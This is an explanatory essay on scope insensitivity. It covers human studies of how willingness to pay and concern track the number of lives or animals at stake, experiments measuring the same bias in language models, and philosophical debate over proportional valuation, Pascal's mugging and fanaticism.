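People seem to have treated the size of the decline as one more feature of the problem, alongside the animal's appeal. If they had multiplied their concern for one animal by the number lost, a steeper decline would have added more dollars for the species they cared about more. This result fits judgment by prototype, but it doesn't show that a mental image was responsible. The account also needs an addition for mixed goods, such as a programme that protects both birds and fish, because no single image represents them. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that people judge these goods by whichever item they value most.

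### Feeling and calculation

*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) argues that how much more people will give to save four endangered animals than to save one depends on whether they value the animals by feeling or by calculation. In its best-known experiment, people considered donating to save either one panda or four, shown either as plain dots or as appealing photographs. People who saw dots offered more for four pandas than for one, while those who saw photographs offered about the same for both.

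Their explanation is that feeling responds to whether any pandas are in danger, and hardly to how many. The value people assign therefore jumps between no pandas and one, then stays almost flat. When people calculate instead, each additional panda still adds value. The typical-image account also predicts a flat response, but this explanation further predicts that less vivid material should make people more sensitive to number.

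That prediction has limits. Four pandas are only four times as many as one, or 0.6 orders of magnitude more, and most people can easily work that out. The bird questionnaire consisted largely of text and numbers, yet responses hardly changed with a hundredfold difference, so removing emotional pictures evidently does not guarantee that people will calculate.

### Lives saved in small and large camps

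Psychophysical numbing is the fall in concern for each further life as the number at risk grows. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) compares it to Weber's law, because one more death is easier to notice among ten than among ten thousand. The paper cites an experiment in which people judged the size of wars by their death tolls, and the judged size grew as the death toll raised to the power of 0.32. A war with nine times as many deaths would then seem about twice as large. The paper says three times, but that would take an exponent of 0.5. When other people saw the same totals expressed as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, so the numbing depended heavily on how the numbers were presented.

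If the badness of a disaster grows this slowly, in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, then reducing deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 is worth about 18 times as much as reducing them from 99,000 to 98,000, although both save 1,000 people.

To test for this, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials of a small country choosing among several programmes. Two would supply clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, and each would save 4,500 lives. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. The students compared each with a transport programme and an employment programme, but never compared the two directly. They used a scale from −6 to +6, where a positive score meant that they preferred to help the refugees. The average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. The gap is small for a 13-point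 scale but unlikely to be due to chance.

Nearly all the students then confirmed that both programmes would save the same number of people. When asked directly, 44% still said it was better to save lives in the small camp, 14% preferred the large camp, and 42% saw no difference.

Few students mentioned practical concerns that could justify preferring the small camp, such as that scarce water might cause a riot in a large camp or that people there might catch cholera again. One student mentioned riots and seven mentioned the spread of disease, several of them as a reason to help the large camp. In a second experiment, 162 students read that a water-purification plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in whichever camp it went to. Again, they rated it more beneficial where fewer people were at risk. In a third, people thought that a treatment for a disease with more potential victims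 had to save many more lives to deserve the same funding.

In these experiments, unlike the bird study, the number of lives saved stays the same and only the number in danger changes. A flattening curve can explain both results, but so can a simpler habit of judging by proportions. The water would save 41% of the small camp and 2% of the large one. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) point out in *Scope Insensitivity* that a percentage, unlike a number of lives, is easy to judge on its own. Saving 80% of the people at risk, for example, is clearly good. Psychologists call this quality "evaluability".

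An experiment described on the website Read the Sequences distinguishes between the two explanations. Average support was 10.4 for a measure that would save 150 lives and 13.6 for one that would save 98% of 150 lives. Since 98% of 150 is 147, people gave more support to saving fewer lives. A preference for high proportions can explain this result, but a curve that rises with the number of lives can't, however flat it is.

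Even where the curve is real, it may not come from how people perceive numbers. A British Academy article proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill few people, so adding a given number of deaths to a small toll raises its rank among remembered events far more than adding the same number to a large one. If that is right, sensitivity should vary between countries, and a medium-sized disaster should be more shocking in a country such as the UK, where mass deaths are rare.

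### One victim and many

With psychophysical numbing, concern still grows as victims are added, but more and more slowly. Some researchers think that total concern can also fall. Dickert and colleagues describe both patterns with a power curve, using an exponent between 0 and 1 for numbing and a negative exponent for a collapse of compassion. With an exponent of −0.2, a hundred victims would arouse only 40% as much concern as one.

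The main evidence that concern falls as numbers grow comes from experiments by Västfjäll and colleagues on appeals for children in need. Dickert and colleagues report that in these experiments, compassion declined as soon as more than one child was in danger. One possible reason is that people find it easier to picture and attend to a single child. They may also dampen their feelings to avoid being overwhelmed, or give less because thinking of the children they can't help makes a donation seem futile. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also counts the preference for helping a high proportion of victims as evidence of fading compassion, since people become less willing to help a fixed number of victims as the total in need grows. That is a weaker claim than saying concern falls even when every victim can be helped.

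Slovic (2006), in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, uses this research to explain why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person stay indifferent to mass murder. The explanation is plausible, but studies of small donations are weak evidence about foreign policy. Governments also fail to stop genocides for reasons unrelated to how many victims a citizen can imagine.

In the related identifiable victim effect, people give more to help a particular person than to help victims known only through statistics. In one experiment that Dickert and colleagues describe, people also gave less to an identified victim when they saw statistics about the wider crisis. Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes of the effect and concluded that the most important was the proportion of the group at risk that is saved. A girl trapped in a well is the whole group at risk, so rescuing her saves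 100% of it.

The identifiable victim effect may not be reliable. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier and colleagues, 2023) repeated a well-known experiment with hypothetical donations and found essentially no difference between gifts to an identified child and gifts to statistical victims. The original experiment used real money, which might explain the discrepancy. But a null result does not show that people respond to numbers properly, because people who give the same to one child as to millions are neglecting scope even if they have no special preference for the child.

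### Paying for the satisfaction of giving

Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed that people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction. Contributing to a good cause feels good, and the feeling depends more on the cause than on how much the money achieves.

They tested this in a telephone survey with three groups of 66 to 78 people. The first group began by valuing improved environmental services, a broad category that was meant to include disaster preparedness, and offered an average of $136. The second began with disaster preparedness and offered $152. The third valued only rescue equipment and personnel, which are one part of preparedness, and offered $123. When the first group then divided its $136 among narrower goods, it allotted an average of $14 to rescue equipment and personnel, about a ninth of what the third group offered.

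Carson disputes nearly every part of this interpretation. Members of the first group had little reason to think that "environmental services" included disaster preparedness. Of the other two groups, the one asked about the larger good did offer more, with a median of $50 compared with $25. And a good is normally worth less to people who have already paid for many others, because they have less money left and less need for it.

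Kahneman and Ritov found some support for the link with satisfaction when they asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum about 37 public issues. Each visitor answered only one type of question. The issues that attracted the largest payments were mostly those that people expected to find most satisfying to support (rank correlation 0.84), but payments correlated just as closely with political support for the measures. The results suggest that all of these answers reflect a general liking for the cause, and they don't show that satisfaction in particular is the reason for paying.

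Many economists reply that motives don't matter as long as people would really pay. This is reasonable if the government only wants to know whether a programme is worth its cost to the public. It helps less if the government must choose between saving 2,000 birds and saving 200,000, because what people would pay for the satisfaction of helping birds is a poor measure of how much better the larger programme is.

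### The scope test and the adding-up test

In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended that surveys of this kind pass a scope test with separate groups. The bird study was one of the few studies the panel mentioned in its report.

Carson defends survey valuation with a list of more than 30 studies that found a statistically significant response to scope. Nineteen of them covered goods that people value largely without using, such as distant wildlife. Many of these studies used larger samples and more careful interviews than the bird study. In the pilot of a survey about toxic chemicals in fish, researchers found no response to scope, but they found one after making the questions easier to understand. The list is strong evidence against the claim that people never respond to scope. However, it includes only studies that found a response,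 uses a lenient threshold for significance, and does not measure how large the responses were.

The same data can support both sides of the debate over scope sensitivity. A study by Peter Diamond and colleagues asked separate groups about three wilderness areas of different sizes and found no significant difference between the amounts they offered to pay. Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalysed the answers using the acreage of each area and found that offers rose significantly with size. The difference was clearer still between offers for one area ($29) and for all 57 ($79). The survey therefore passes the scope test easily, but that one area contained about a tenth of the land, so offers less than tripled for about ten times as much land, which gives an exponent of about 0.44.

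Diamond proposed a stricter standard, the adding-up test. If A and B are two parts of a good, then, apart from the effect of having less money after paying for the first part,

value of A and B together = value of A + value of B to someone who already has A

To run the test, researchers ask one group what they would pay for the whole, another what they would pay for A, and a third what they would pay for B after explaining that A is already provided. The test requires only that the amounts for A and B add up to the amount for the whole. The amounts need not be proportional to quantity, because B may be worth less to people who already have A. The average offers in the bird study, $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, are consistent only if a household that had already saved the first 2,000 birds would pay just $8 for the other 198,000. The researchers never asked anyone that question,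 so the study doesn't show whether people would fail the test.

Kahneman and colleagues expect surveys of almost any design to fail the test. They cite a study in which people were willing to pay $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone, but only $0.29 when they divided up what they would pay for a larger set of environmental programmes. In several studies, reminding people of other goods they might want made little difference, which counts against the explanation that they forgot the alternatives.

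Carson objects that tests of magnitude depend on strong assumptions about what people want. Diamond's analysis of the bird study, for example, treats preventing 2,000 birds from drowning in oil as equivalent to adding 2,000 birds to the population, and many people would see a difference. Respondents may also offer less for a very large programme because they doubt it will work, which is easy to mistake for scope neglect. In a survey about Kentucky horse farms, people offered less to preserve all of them than to preserve 75%, probably because they found the complete plan implausible.

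More recent studies have not settled the matter. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, review economists' explanations and test for scope sensitivity using oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, but their main analysis was ambiguous. Sund and Svensson (2017), in *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY*, surveyed 1,400 people about health improvements and did not find the higher offers they expected for larger gains. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, was still arguing with Desvousges and two co-authors about which methods of analysis are acceptable.

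### Several quantities side by side

Seeing several quantities together gives people a standard for comparison, but critics of surveys suspect that respondents simply write a bigger number next to a bigger quantity. That can't fully explain the answers to a California survey about three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake. People valued the second rise even more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would topple many of the lake's famous mineral towers.

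People who notice how large a quantity is may still not respond in proportion to it. In a US experiment, 600 people each made three trade-offs between lives and money for the country as a whole. Some were told that a regulation would prolong 10, 100 or 1,000 lives and stated what cost would be acceptable. Others were told that it would cost $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion and stated how many lives it would have to prolong. Answers generally changed less than tenfold for each tenfold step, although some subgroups responded in proportion or even more strongly. It made no difference whether the quantities rose or fell from one question to the next.

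As a result, the implied value of a life moved in opposite directions. If people accept a cost of $100 million to save 10 lives but only $500 million to save 100, the value per life falls from $10 million to $5 million. If they require 10 lives saved for $100 million but only 50 for $1 billion, it rises from $10 million to $20 million.

Numbing alone can't explain both patterns. If each additional life mattered less, people should have required more than ten times as many lives to justify ten times the cost, but they required less than ten times as many. Numbing towards money can't explain both patterns either. If the acceptable cost grows as the number of lives to the power b, the required number of lives must grow as the cost to the power 1/b. If one exponent is 0.5, for example, the other must be 2. The exponents can't both be below 1, yet both groups responded less than proportionally.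 People evidently adjusted their answers too little whether they answered in dollars or in lives, so at least part of the weak response arises when they turn a judgment into a number.

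## When language models' judgments follow quantity

People often adjust their answers too little when a quantity changes, and language models learn from text that people wrote. In an early informal test, gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023, was asked what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that kept each affected employee from working one day a week. The suggested share stopped changing once the problem affected more than 25% of the workforce, and it was nearly the same when affected employees couldn't work at all. Asking the model to explain its reasoning didn't help. The suggested share grew with the problem only when all the questions came in one chat, so that the model's earlier answers were part of its input.

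### Rating wins and losses

Marks and Vollberg also found that context matters in a larger test, with wins and losses of £0.20 to £12. Each model imagined picking one of two shapes, with a 50% chance of winning or losing a stated sum, then rated that outcome from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The test used 20 sums, and each model completed the task 30 times. The researchers fitted separate response exponents for wins and losses.

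Nine of the ten models had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The largest sum was 60 times the smallest. When these nine models rated one outcome per prompt, the highest exponent was 0.37, which means the largest sum was rated only about 4.5 times as high as the smallest. An exponent of 0.03 means it was rated only 13% higher. GPT-4o mini had one of the flattest curves. It rated a win of 20 pence at about 46 out of 50, which left almost no room to rate anything better. GPT-5.2's ratings for wins ran from about 9 to 30, so it had plenty of room to rate the larger wins higher.

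Two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, also did the task in two other conditions. In the memory condition, they still rated one outcome at a time, but each prompt began with their earlier questions and answers. In the joint condition, they rated all the outcomes together in a numbered list. The table gives the exponents for wins and how many times higher each model's curve was at £12 than at 20 pence. If responses were proportional, the curve would be 60 times higher.

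| What the model could see | Kimi K2.5: exponent | Kimi K2.5: £12 compared with £0.20 | GPT-5 nano: exponent | GPT-5 nano: £12 compared with £0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 0.20 | 2.3 times | 0.16 | 1.9 times |
| One outcome and its earlier answers | 0.56 | 10 times | 0.34 | 4 times |
| All outcomes together | 0.96 | 51 times | 0.98 | 55 times |

The nearly proportional ratings are consistent, but they don't necessarily reflect judgments about how winning or losing the money would feel. In 25 of its 30 runs with the full list, GPT-5 nano gave the amount itself as the rating, which requires no such judgment. Winning £12 scored 12 and losing £12 scored −12. Kimi K2.5 stretched its ratings so that a £12 win scored about 50, the top of the scale.

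A list also changes the form of the answer, and may encourage a model to spread its ratings out. The memory condition avoids this problem because the model still gives one rating at a time. Its ratings still became more proportional, so seeing other amounts probably has an effect apart from the list format. The runs varied widely. Some were almost linear, while in others the ratings jumped at the smallest amounts and then hardly rose. Early answers may have constrained later ones, because a model that first rates a £1 win at 40 has only 10 points left for larger wins.

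The pattern also appeared when the two models were asked to imagine owning shares whose price had moved by 0.2% to 12%. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for separate prompts, 0.52 to 0.68 with memory and 0.98 to 0.99 in a list.

### Choices that track expected value

The nine models also chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. A gamble's expected value is found by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results, so a 50% chance of winning £10 has an expected value of £5. Five models took the gamble in at least 94% of the trials where it had the higher expected value, and in no more than 10% of the trials where the sure amount was worth more. Expected value was a weaker guide to the choices of Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o mini took the gamble more than half the time even when its expected value was lower, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled.

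A model that chose by its separate ratings would behave very differently. With an exponent of 0.2, a 50% chance of £10 is worth only as much as a certain 31 pence, because

0.5 × 10^0.2 ≈ 0.31^0.2

Such a model would prefer a guaranteed 40 pence to a coin toss for £10. Marks and Vollberg found that each run's ratings didn't reliably predict its choices better than the amounts of money did.

One likely reason is that a choice puts at least two amounts side by side, while a separate rating gives the model nothing to compare. A model can also calculate an expected value, but it can't calculate how £5 would feel. More context doesn't always help. Without its earlier answers in view, Kimi K2.5 took the better gamble 94% of the time and the worse one 10% of the time, compared with 74% and 26% when it could see them.

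Models may also respond to the size of a number when they shouldn't. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same factor doesn't change which option has the highest expected payoff, but it affected how often models cooperated in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). The effect depended on the model and the language of the prompt, and four of the five models were most sensitive to payoff scale in English.

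### Donations for one victim and for millions

Charity appeals allow a closer comparison with the human experiments. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran ten experiments on 16 models, with 51,955 trials in total. In most of the experiments, Raiyan told the model to imagine that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars.

In one experiment, the average donation fell from $3.29 for one hungry child in Mali to $2.38 for three million, which gives a response exponent of −0.02. Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but it is closer to a collapse of compassion because donations fell instead of levelling off.

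The $5 limit makes it impossible to tell how far the models were from a proportional response. Donations of $1 to $5 can differ by at most a factor of five, so the highest possible exponent between one victim and three million is 0.11. Starting from the actual average of $3.29, the exponent would be only 0.03 even if every donation for three million children were $5. The experiment can be used to tell whether donations rise or fall, but it gives little information about how much more the models think three million victims matter.

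Even the fall in giving is hard to interpret. The appeal for one victim gave the child's name and age, while appeals for larger numbers described a crowd, so some of the difference may come from those details. Giving less to a vast crisis can also be a reasoned choice. Three dollars buys the same food whether one child is hungry or three million are. A donor might think that a small gift is more likely to make the difference for a single child, or that governments already fund relief for large famines. Asking which crisis is worse, or how much a government should spend on each, would better test whether the model's judgments follow the numbers.

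The same objections apply to a comparison between one sick child and a group of eight. When the appeal fully described every child, donations averaged $3.60 for one child and $3.59 for eight. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect", but a donor with at most $5 to give can't offer eight times as much. Without descriptions, donations averaged $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight.

These averages combine models that behave very differently. The number of victims explained 33% of the variation in Llama 3 70B's donations, but none of the variation for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B or Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Another experiment compared an appeal for a named child with statistics about millions of hungry people:

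| Model | Named child | Millions of people |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | $5.00 | $4.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash donated all its money every time, so its donations can't show whether it favored either appeal. GPT-OSS-120B's results depended on the setting that controls how random its answers are. With no randomness, it gave $3.80 to the child and $4.20 to the millions, but with some randomness it gave $5.00 to the child and $2.80 to the millions.

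Raiyan's exact figures are also uncertain, because the main text gives overall averages of $4.06 for the child and $3.79 for the millions, but an appendix that splits the trials by randomness gives averages of at most $3.62 and $3.40.

### Reasoning instructions and lessons about bias

Raiyan also tested whether telling models to think step by step would change the gap between the named child and the millions:

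| What the model had to think about | Named child | Millions of people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 |
| Ordinary: the situation, how many people it could help, effective giving | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 |
| Empathetic: the victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 |
| Utilitarian: lives saved per dollar, total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 |

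Ordinary reasoning more than doubled the gap, even though the instruction mentioned the number of people the model could help. Only the utilitarian instruction made the gap small enough to be due to chance, mainly by raising donations to the millions by 40 cents.

Raiyan suggests that a model writing about a named child builds up sympathy with each step, but hasn't checked this against the models' written reasoning. The prompt also required an exact format, with the donation first and a brief explanation last, so a model that followed it would have written the amount before any visible reasoning. Unless the model reasoned out of sight first, the instruction could only have worked as a hint about what to consider.

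Teaching models about the bias made it worse. Before some appeals, Raiyan inserted a paragraph explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Donations to the named child stayed the same, while donations to the millions fell by 18 cents, so the gap widened from $0.36 to $0.54. The models knew about the effect and described it correctly about 94% of the time when asked directly. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, responded as intended, giving less to the child without giving less to the millions.

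The lesson described how people behave without calling it a mistake, and the models had instructions to answer "as a person would", so imitating the behaviour in the lesson was a reasonable way to follow the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 0.27 standard deviations with a version that called the preference irrational and told the models to be consistent. It was 0.35 with a version that only described the tendency.

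Showing both causes together didn't make the models favour the millions either. When they could split the $5, they gave an average of $2.47 to the child and $1.28 to a fund for the millions, and kept the rest. The wins in Marks and Vollberg's lists differed only in size, so comparing them drew attention to size. The child and the fund also differed in vividness, which a side-by-side comparison makes easier to see too.

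### Exchange rates between lives

A forced choice avoids both the $5 limit and the rating scale. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from two countries. From these choices they estimated the utility of each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to prefer. For each group of people, they then fitted the curve

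U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people, a sets how strongly utility follows that number, and b sets the general level for the group. The curve often fitted very well, and the researchers left out the cases where it didn't.

On this curve, every tenfold increase adds the same utility, so going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds as much as going from 100,000 to a million. A gamble with equal chances of saving one person or a million would be no better than saving 1,000 for certain.

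However, the curve may not describe how much the model values lives, because the utilities depend on how consistently it prefers one option to another. If a model valued lives in proportion to their number but compared numbers with the error that Weber's law predicts, it would choose 200 lives over 100 as reliably as 2,000 over 1,000. Its choices would then produce the same logarithmic curve. The researchers did find that larger models valued a lottery at close to the average utility of its outcomes, which suggests that the utilities measure more than consistency. But they tested this on a general set of outcomes, not specifically on different numbers of lives.

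The researchers used the curves to work out how many people from one group the model would trade for one person from another. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

e^((b₁ − b₂) / a)

By this method, GPT-4o treated roughly 10 American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. These exchange rates can be large even when the preference between groups is slight, because a is in the denominator and a weak response to quantity makes it small. If a model barely prefers saving 1,000 people to saving 100, a slight preference for one nationality can outweigh a tenfold difference in lives.

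A critic who reran the experiment objected that the model was asked which of two states of the world it preferred without being told that the people in the other option would die. When the critic added this, GPT-4o's exchange rates fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life.

The paper's lead author replied that the original wording deliberately had the model compare two pieces of news. Adding deaths changes the states of the world being compared, the author argued, so the utilities should differ. The author agreed that models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

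The critic answered that preferences about news don't show the value of a life. Anyone who hears that an American has survived malaria also learns that an American caught it, which is rare and could mean an outbreak. So someone could prefer to hear about a survivor in Nigeria without thinking that Nigerian lives are worth more.

The critic is right that the size of the exchange rates is unreliable, since one reasonable change of wording removed most of the difference. The researchers had shown that the utilities were stable across languages, typing errors and small rephrasings, but none of those changes made clear what would happen to the other group. The ranking stayed the same under both wordings, with Nigerian lives above Japanese and Japanese above American. It isn't clear why the new wording brought the exchange rates closer to 1. It may have weakened the preference between nationalities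 or, by stating both the rescues and the deaths, strengthened the response to the numbers.

### When the rating scale changes the answer

The choice of rating scale can also affect a model's answers. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. The scales differed in their number of points and in whether they included fractions or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved a text's score by about a tenth of the scale on average. When the researchers divided each scale into low, middle and high thirds, about 20% of texts changed category.

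Toxicity scores were the least stable. On scales that ran from negative to positive numbers, the models rated many more texts as highly toxic. They apparently took 0, the midpoint, to mean "not toxic". Detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference.

Shifts like these would change a response exponent, although Jo and colleagues didn't vary the size of a harm. Suppose a model rates two harms, one a hundred times larger than the other, at 2 and 4 out of 10. The exponent is 0.15. If a different scale raises both ratings by a tenth of its length, to the equivalent of 3 and 5 out of 10, the exponent falls to 0.11 even though the gap between the ratings is the same. An exponent calculated from ratings therefore means little unless a rating of zero means none of the thing being rated.

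### Why the responses are weak

Imitation of human text probably explains part of the weak response. Marks and Vollberg's tenth model was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had been trained only to predict text. Its exponent was about 0.07, so a model's response can be very flat even before it is trained to be an assistant. This evidence is preliminary because the base model answered an earlier version of the prompt.

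If models are imitating people, they do it inaccurately. The standard estimate of the exponent from people's choices about money is 0.88, far above the exponents from the models' separate ratings, although choices and ratings aren't directly comparable. Eight of the nine post-trained models also rated feelings about wins as stronger overall than feelings about equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment rated the two about equally. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may have picked up a positive slant from written language, which uses positive emotion words more often than negative ones.

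The evidence that post-training makes the problem worse is weaker. Raiyan argues that post-training amplifies the preference for identifiable victims, because the gap between the named child and the millions was 0.47 standard deviations in the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.38 in the post-trained version. But in dollars, the gap grew only from $0.86 to $0.99. Most of the increase in standard deviations comes from the post-trained model's answers varying less. GPT-5.2, which was also post-trained, favoured the millions.

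Limited answer scales explain some results, including the donations capped at $5 and GPT-4o mini's ratings close to 50. They can't fully explain Marks and Vollberg's findings. Ratings from about 1 to 50 leave room for a proportional response to a 60-fold range of money, and the two models responded almost proportionally when they saw the full list. However, Marks and Vollberg didn't test a wider or unlimited scale, and a 50-point scale would be too short for quantities that differ by a factor of a million.

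The strongest evidence points to prompts that contain only one item, because the ratings changed so much when the models saw other amounts on the same scale. Models, like people, have nothing to compare a single amount with. This doesn't explain why their default ratings are so flat, but it suggests that giving the model reference amounts along with the question would help.

More capable models won't necessarily be less sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) measured how much models' choices of a premium option depended on whether cues were about pleasure or practical use. The two largest of four Qwen 3 models responded less than the two smaller ones, but the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 responded about three times as strongly as the 4-billion-parameter version. Letting models reason before they chose didn't consistently reduce the effect.

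The newest models in these studies include GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which Jo and colleagues ran at their lowest reasoning settings. In the three open models they tested, more reasoning made the scores slightly less dependent on the rating scale. A good test of scope sensitivity in a newer model would set no upper limit on its answers, use quantities several orders of magnitude apart, and present them both separately and together. Marks and Vollberg spent only about $70 on access to their models, so such a test needn't be expensive.

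## How much value should grow with quantity

A weak response to quantity is a mistake only if more is at stake when the quantity grows. That depends on what people are counting, since the value of lives, loaves of bread and wild ducks may grow with quantity in different ways. It also depends on whether someone is judging an outcome or deciding how much to pay for it.

### Why each life should count the same

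The simplest rule is to value lives in proportion to their number, which means a response exponent of 1. The argument for it is that the thousandth person to die loses as much as the first. Dickert and colleagues note that the rule assumes each further rescue costs about the same, as when every child needs one dose of the same vaccine.

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the value of saving one person can't meaningfully be added to the value of saving another. On this view, someone who can save either one person or 50 others should flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

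Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* compares rescues in a way that offers a reply to Taurek. Suppose that none of the 51 people knows which group they will be in. A coin flip gives each of them a 50% chance of survival, while a policy of saving the larger group gives each a 50/51 chance, or about 98%. Everyone therefore has reason to prefer the policy, without adding up any lives. If it makes no moral difference who is in which group, rescuers should still save the 50 once everyone knows where they are. Taurek could reject that last step, because the person who turns out to be alone no longer has any reason to agree.

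Sometimes the value of saving lives should grow faster than the number saved. Dickert and colleagues suggest that once deaths threaten the survival of a whole group, each further death matters more than the one before, which gives an exponent above 1. They add that this could in theory justify the preference for saving refugees in the smaller of two camps, if losing that many people would destroy the smaller camp.

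### When less than proportional is right

A hungry person gains more from the first loaf of bread than from the fifth. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts that dollars and apples lose value this way, because they matter only for what people can do with them. But the fifth loaf is worth less because the person eating it has already had four. Loaves given to five different hungry people don't lose value this way, and neither do rescues of five different people.

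It is harder to say how much value should grow with quantity for wildlife, because people care about it for different reasons. Anyone who minds the suffering of each bird should find 200,000 deaths about a hundred times as bad as 2,000. Someone who cares only about the survival of the species may reasonably see little difference, because breeding might soon make up for even the largest loss in the bird survey, about 2% of the flyway's waterfowl.

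Thinking in percentages doesn't by itself justify a flat response, because the share of birds lost also rises about a hundredfold from the smallest figure to the largest. A flat response makes sense only if small losses do no lasting harm. By the same reasoning, if a population needs 10,000 animals to survive, the response should be very steep around that number, because the losses that take the population below it may matter more than all the earlier ones together.

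### What an outcome is worth and what one person should pay

Even if one disaster is a hundred times as bad as another, a household may have good reason not to offer a hundred times as much to prevent the worse one. The household's budget is limited, and a small gift often does the same amount of good however large the problem is.

Neither reason justifies the answers to the bird survey, which was about a rule that covered all the ponds. The cost of such a rule can be large in total and still small for each household. Suppose saving a bird is worth $10 to the country. Preventing 2,000 deaths is then worth $20,000, and preventing 200,000 is worth $2 million. Shared among a million households, that is 2 cents or $2 each. Each household's payment is proportional to the number of birds saved, and no household has to offer thousands of dollars.

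### Multiplying by tiny probabilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, popularised the slogan "shut up and multiply", which means multiplying the value of one life by the number of lives and the probability of saving them, and accepting the answer even if it feels wrong. Some critics reply that the obvious numbers may be the wrong ones to multiply. If a habitat can support only so many birds, for example, rescuing 5,000 may leave the population hardly larger than rescuing 50 would. That is a good reason to choose the numbers more carefully, but it isn't an argument against multiplying them.

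Tiny probabilities are a more serious problem. Suppose a rescuer can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a gamble that has a 10^-10 chance (one in 10 billion) of saving 10^15 people and otherwise saves no one. The gamble's expected value is

10^-10 × 10^15 = 10^5 = 100,000 lives

so a rescuer who maximises expected value should choose the gamble, which comes out 100 times better. Yet it is almost certain that 1,000 people will die and the gamble will save nobody.

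Since 10^15 is more than 100,000 times the number of people alive today, the example only makes sense if it is about future generations. Kowalczyk cites a real argument of this kind from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of 1% might be 100 times as important as saving a million lives, because humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years.

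One defence of expected value is that it works out well in the long run. If people faced the rescuer's choice 10 billion times and always gambled, they would give up 10^13 lives and could expect about one success, which would save 10^15. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that nobody lives long enough for such gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that the gambles do average out across all of them. But this holds only if the gambles are independent, and gambles that all depend on whether humanity survives will succeed or fail together.

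The best-known example of the problem is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The mugger then promises 10^18 happy days in return for the wallet. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, compared with one for the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

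Earlier in the story, Pascal turned down a promise of 2,000 times the wallet's contents because he found larger promises less believable. His mistake may be that he later accepts the same probability for every promise, however large. If his trust fell at least as fast as the promises grew, the mugger could never persuade him. Others reply that keeping the wallet may bring equally tiny chances of equally large rewards, which would cancel out the offer.

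Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted he had no satisfactory solution. In a later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, instead of to magic, which makes the offer harder to dismiss as a lie.

### The case for fanaticism

In this debate, fanaticism is the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, however small, that probability of getting some larger finite good is better than getting the first good for certain. Maximising expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, but several arguments for fanaticism don't assume that we should maximise expected value.

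Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years with probability 0.999². After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

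Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- A tiny chance of an enormous gain can be better than any sure thing. They call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
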